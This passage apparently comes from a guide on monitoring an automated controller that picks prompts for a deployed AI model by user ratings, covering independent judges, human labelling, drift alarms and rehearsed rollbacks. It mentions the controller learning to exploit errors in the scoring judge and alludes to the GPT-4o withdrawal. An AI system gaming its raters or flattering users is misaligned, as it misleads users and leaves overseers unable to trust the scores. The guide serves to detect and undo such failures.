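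From the first live request, a judge from another model family should score a sample of answers without influencing the controller. People should also label a fixed number of answers for each prompt and each important kind of request. A random sample shows how often answers are unsafe, but a separate sample of the highest-scoring answers is better for finding errors that the controller has learned to exploit. If the operator starts choosing prompts by the second judge's scores, that judge is no longer independent and the operator needs another. The human reviewers should be able to stop the rollout even when ratings are good. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI committed to blocking launches in such cases.

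Alarms should cover each prompt and each kind of request separately. Warning signs include a sudden shift towards one prompt, a growing gap between the two judges' scores, a rise in failed judge calls and a burst of ratings from a few accounts. The operator can also keep 500 old answers with human labels and have the judge score them again every day. If those scores change, the judge has changed. If they stay the same but new answers to a fixed set of requests score differently, the model or the prompt is the more likely cause.

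Before launch, the operator should set the conditions for a rollback and rehearse it. One switch should turn off the controller and restore a single prompt that has passed the current tests with the current model, rather than the previous version, which may have the same fault, as OpenAI's did. Before restarting the controller, the operator should also remove the ratings collected during the fault, or the controller will learn the same mistake again.
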